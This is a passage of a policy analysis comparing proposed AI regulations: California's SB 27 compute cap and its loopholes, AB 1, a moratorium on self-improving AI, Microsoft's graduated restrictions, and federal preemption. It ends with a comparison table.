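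Both rules are fixed limits in form, because the statute would contain the percentage and the length of the wait. But legislators have left both figures blank, so nobody can yet judge how strict the bill is. A cap of 90% might change almost nothing, while a cap of 10% would transform the industry.

From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also set adjustable limits. It could require a minimum share of computing to be used for safety and restrict the pace of progress in other ways. Mowshowitz thinks these powers could include "absolute limits on capability advancement", which the government would adjust over time. That would make SB 27 much more like the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, which the agency revised itself, than like a numerical limit that only legislators can change.

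None of these is a risk threshold. The cap restricts computing, which is easier to count than the chance of a disaster, and is meant to allow time for safety research and wider agreements. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. A developer with excellent safeguards would face the same cap as a reckless one. Supporters can reply that nobody yet knows how to measure the difference, though that is also a reason to let the agency relax the cap for a company that finds a convincing way to show its safeguards work.

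A limit on how fast capabilities improve would be harder to apply than a cap on computing power, because estimates of that speed vary widely, as they did for Anthropic. To avoid a court defeat like OSHA's over benzene, legislators should probably state what evidence would justify tightening a limit.

#### Ways around the cap

Lifland and colleagues support the two restrictions, but their criticism is more damaging than the usual complaints about red tape. Both restrictions cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues think training methods now improve so fast that a new model below this threshold could probably beat the older, larger models still available under a waiting period of several months. A company could then continue its research with small models and obey the law. They want legislators to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models.

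Another weak point is that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company with several kinds of chip could divide them between research and customer use in whatever way made the research share look smallest. Developers would report monthly on how they use their computing, but independent checks of those reports wouldn't begin until October 1, 2028, a year and a half after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. If both bills pass, the embedded evaluators in AB 1 might notice a false report.

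A startup could also do AI research with a large developer's newest model without any waiting period, and its discoveries might reach the developer. The bill would allow court orders and daily fines of $1 million per violation or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, though legislators have left that percentage blank too.

The legislature would also have to act quickly. Its session begins in earnest on January 4, according to White, less than three months before the cap is due to start. In California, a bill can normally take effect that quickly only if two-thirds of each house votes to treat it as urgent. Lifland and colleagues fear that even an April start may be too late, because most of them expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers later in 2027, and one puts his median in May. If this happens ten years later than they expect and officials can't loosen the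 limits, the state will have slowed a useful technology for little benefit.

Mowshowitz argues that these bills put the leading laboratories at a disadvantage, because they restrict OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and leave smaller rivals alone. Opponents may say instead that the rules protect the leaders from competition. Mowshowitz seems right about SB 27, whose cap covers only companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research. This is less clear for AB 1, because a developer that spends $110 million will find evaluators and pre-release assessments a heavier burden than one that spends $20 billion.

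Research could also move to places where the cap doesn't apply. Supporters hope that slowing research in California would give the federal government and other governments time to act, but a cap in one state can't guarantee that they will.

A third approach is to stop the research. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that state senators introduced a separate package on the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium is a fixed limit at zero, so officials don't have to choose a percentage. They still have to decide what counts as self-improvement when AI already writes much of the code at leading laboratories, which may be harder than drawing any of the lines in SB 27.

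### Microsoft's ladder of restrictions

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes giving governments legal authority in advance to apply stronger measures as risk increases, to avoid a choice between a light rule and a ban. Governments could start by asking for information, tests, safeguards or monitoring, or by setting conditions on how a company releases a model. If that wasn't enough, they could restrict access to resources such as computing power, or permit "stronger public control".

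Government testing before release would become compulsory for frontier models. For autonomous AI research, the company proposes "graduated boundaries". People could still use AI to help with research they direct, but safeguards and limits would tighten as AI worked more independently and became more capable. This avoids some of the problems of a moratorium because it distinguishes an assistant that suggests code from a system that designs its own successor.

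A ladder can make sense when evidence is poor, because officials can justify a cheaper step on much weaker evidence than a ban. Suppose again that a capability would do harm worth 20 a year if it is dangerous, and that a ban would cost 10 a year if it is safe. A ban is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above one in three. Now suppose that compulsory monitoring costs 1 and prevents half the harm. Compared with doing nothing, monitoring is worthwhile once the chance of danger passes one in eleven. Officials may also learn from the monitoring whether they need the ban.

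It is hard to decide when to move up the ladder to a stricter step. A law could name the test results that trigger each step, which would turn the steps into adjustable or fixed limits. Without such triggers, officials must decide case by case, and a company can argue each time that one more round of testing would be enough. Officials may also keep choosing the next small step when a danger is growing faster than they are responding. An emergency power to skip steps, like the one in AB 1, would help.

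Microsoft's paper is also less definite than one of its headings suggests. The heading calls for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, but the summary asks for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put them off-limits. Microsoft also has its own interests here, since it develops models and sells the computing power that governments might restrict. Still, its request for compulsory government testing is very different from the industry's position on SB 1047 in 2024.

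British legislators have identified many of the same missing powers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists what Britain's rules lack, including acceptable levels of risk, independent verification, controls on internal use and training, and a power to stop. The committee treats irreversible releases separately and wants stronger safeguards for them. Any of the designs here could make the same distinction, and probably should, because an emergency order can't recall published weights.

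### Congress could stop the states at disclosure, or before it

A valid federal law could override all of California's plans even if the legislature passes them (this is called preemption). The draft Great American AI Act, which has supporters in both parties, would create a federal framework and block state and local laws "specifically regulating AI-model development" for three years after enactment, according to Newsweek. Its backers haven't formally introduced it, so the wording may change. The new Congress begins on January 3.

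SB 27 would be an obvious target of the draft because it regulates little except model development. The draft might also block AB 1's evaluators and its rules on training and internal use, but a rule about selling a finished model might survive if courts read "development" narrowly. Even parts of SB 53 could be in doubt, because a safety framework covers how a company develops its models. General laws on fraud, unfair competition or negligence would be safer because they don't single out AI.

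If Congress passed the act on July 1, 2027, states couldn't enforce the laws it covers until July 2030. SB 27's cap might be in effect for only three months.

There are good reasons to regulate AI federally, but a preemption clause doesn't guarantee a strong federal standard. A developer can't sensibly train one model under a 40% cap in California and a 60% cap in New York, and Californians would be deciding how fast a national industry may move. Federal agencies also have intelligence on terrorists and foreign governments that states lack. But if the federal framework mostly required disclosure, Congress would have chosen disclosure over limits for the whole country for three years, during which AI might change more than it has in the previous ten.

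Newsroom America reports that Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Treating it as a floor would let states go further, but rules would then differ between states. Congress could also choose to override a state limit only where it had set a federal limit on the same danger. Companies would then have one rule on each subject, and no state would lose a protection before a federal one had replaced it.

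### The designs side by side

The entries for AB 1 and SB 27 describe the bills at their introduction.

| Design | Who sets the level? | When? | On what evidence? | What follows a breach? | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, subject to the AI Office | Before a model reaches the tier | Mostly the developer's tests; the Office can run its own | The developer must stop; the Office can seek changes or a recall, with fines up to 3% of turnover | Developer-set thresholds and case-by-case powers |
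| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Possibly the verifier | When a verifier reviews a model | Outside assessments and audits | The verifier recommends changes | Independent verification |
| Approval before release | The regulator | Before release, or before training | Tests that the regulator requires | The developer may not proceed | Case-by-case power |
| AB 1 | Legislators name the dangers; officials judge each case | Before internal use and release, and in emergencies | The developer's assessments, embedded evaluators and incident reports | Penalties, or an order to suspend training, use or release | Duties without a number, and case-by-case powers |
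| SB 27 | Legislators first, then the Office of Emergency Services | From April 2027; agency powers from July 2027 | Reports on computing, with outside checks from October 2028 | Court orders and daily fines | Fixed limits with the figures still blank, and adjustable limits |
| Microsoft's proposal | Legislators grant the powers; officials apply them | Powers in advance, stronger measures as risk grows | Company, outside and government tests | Stronger restrictions, up to limits on computing | Case-by-case powers, unless the law names triggers |
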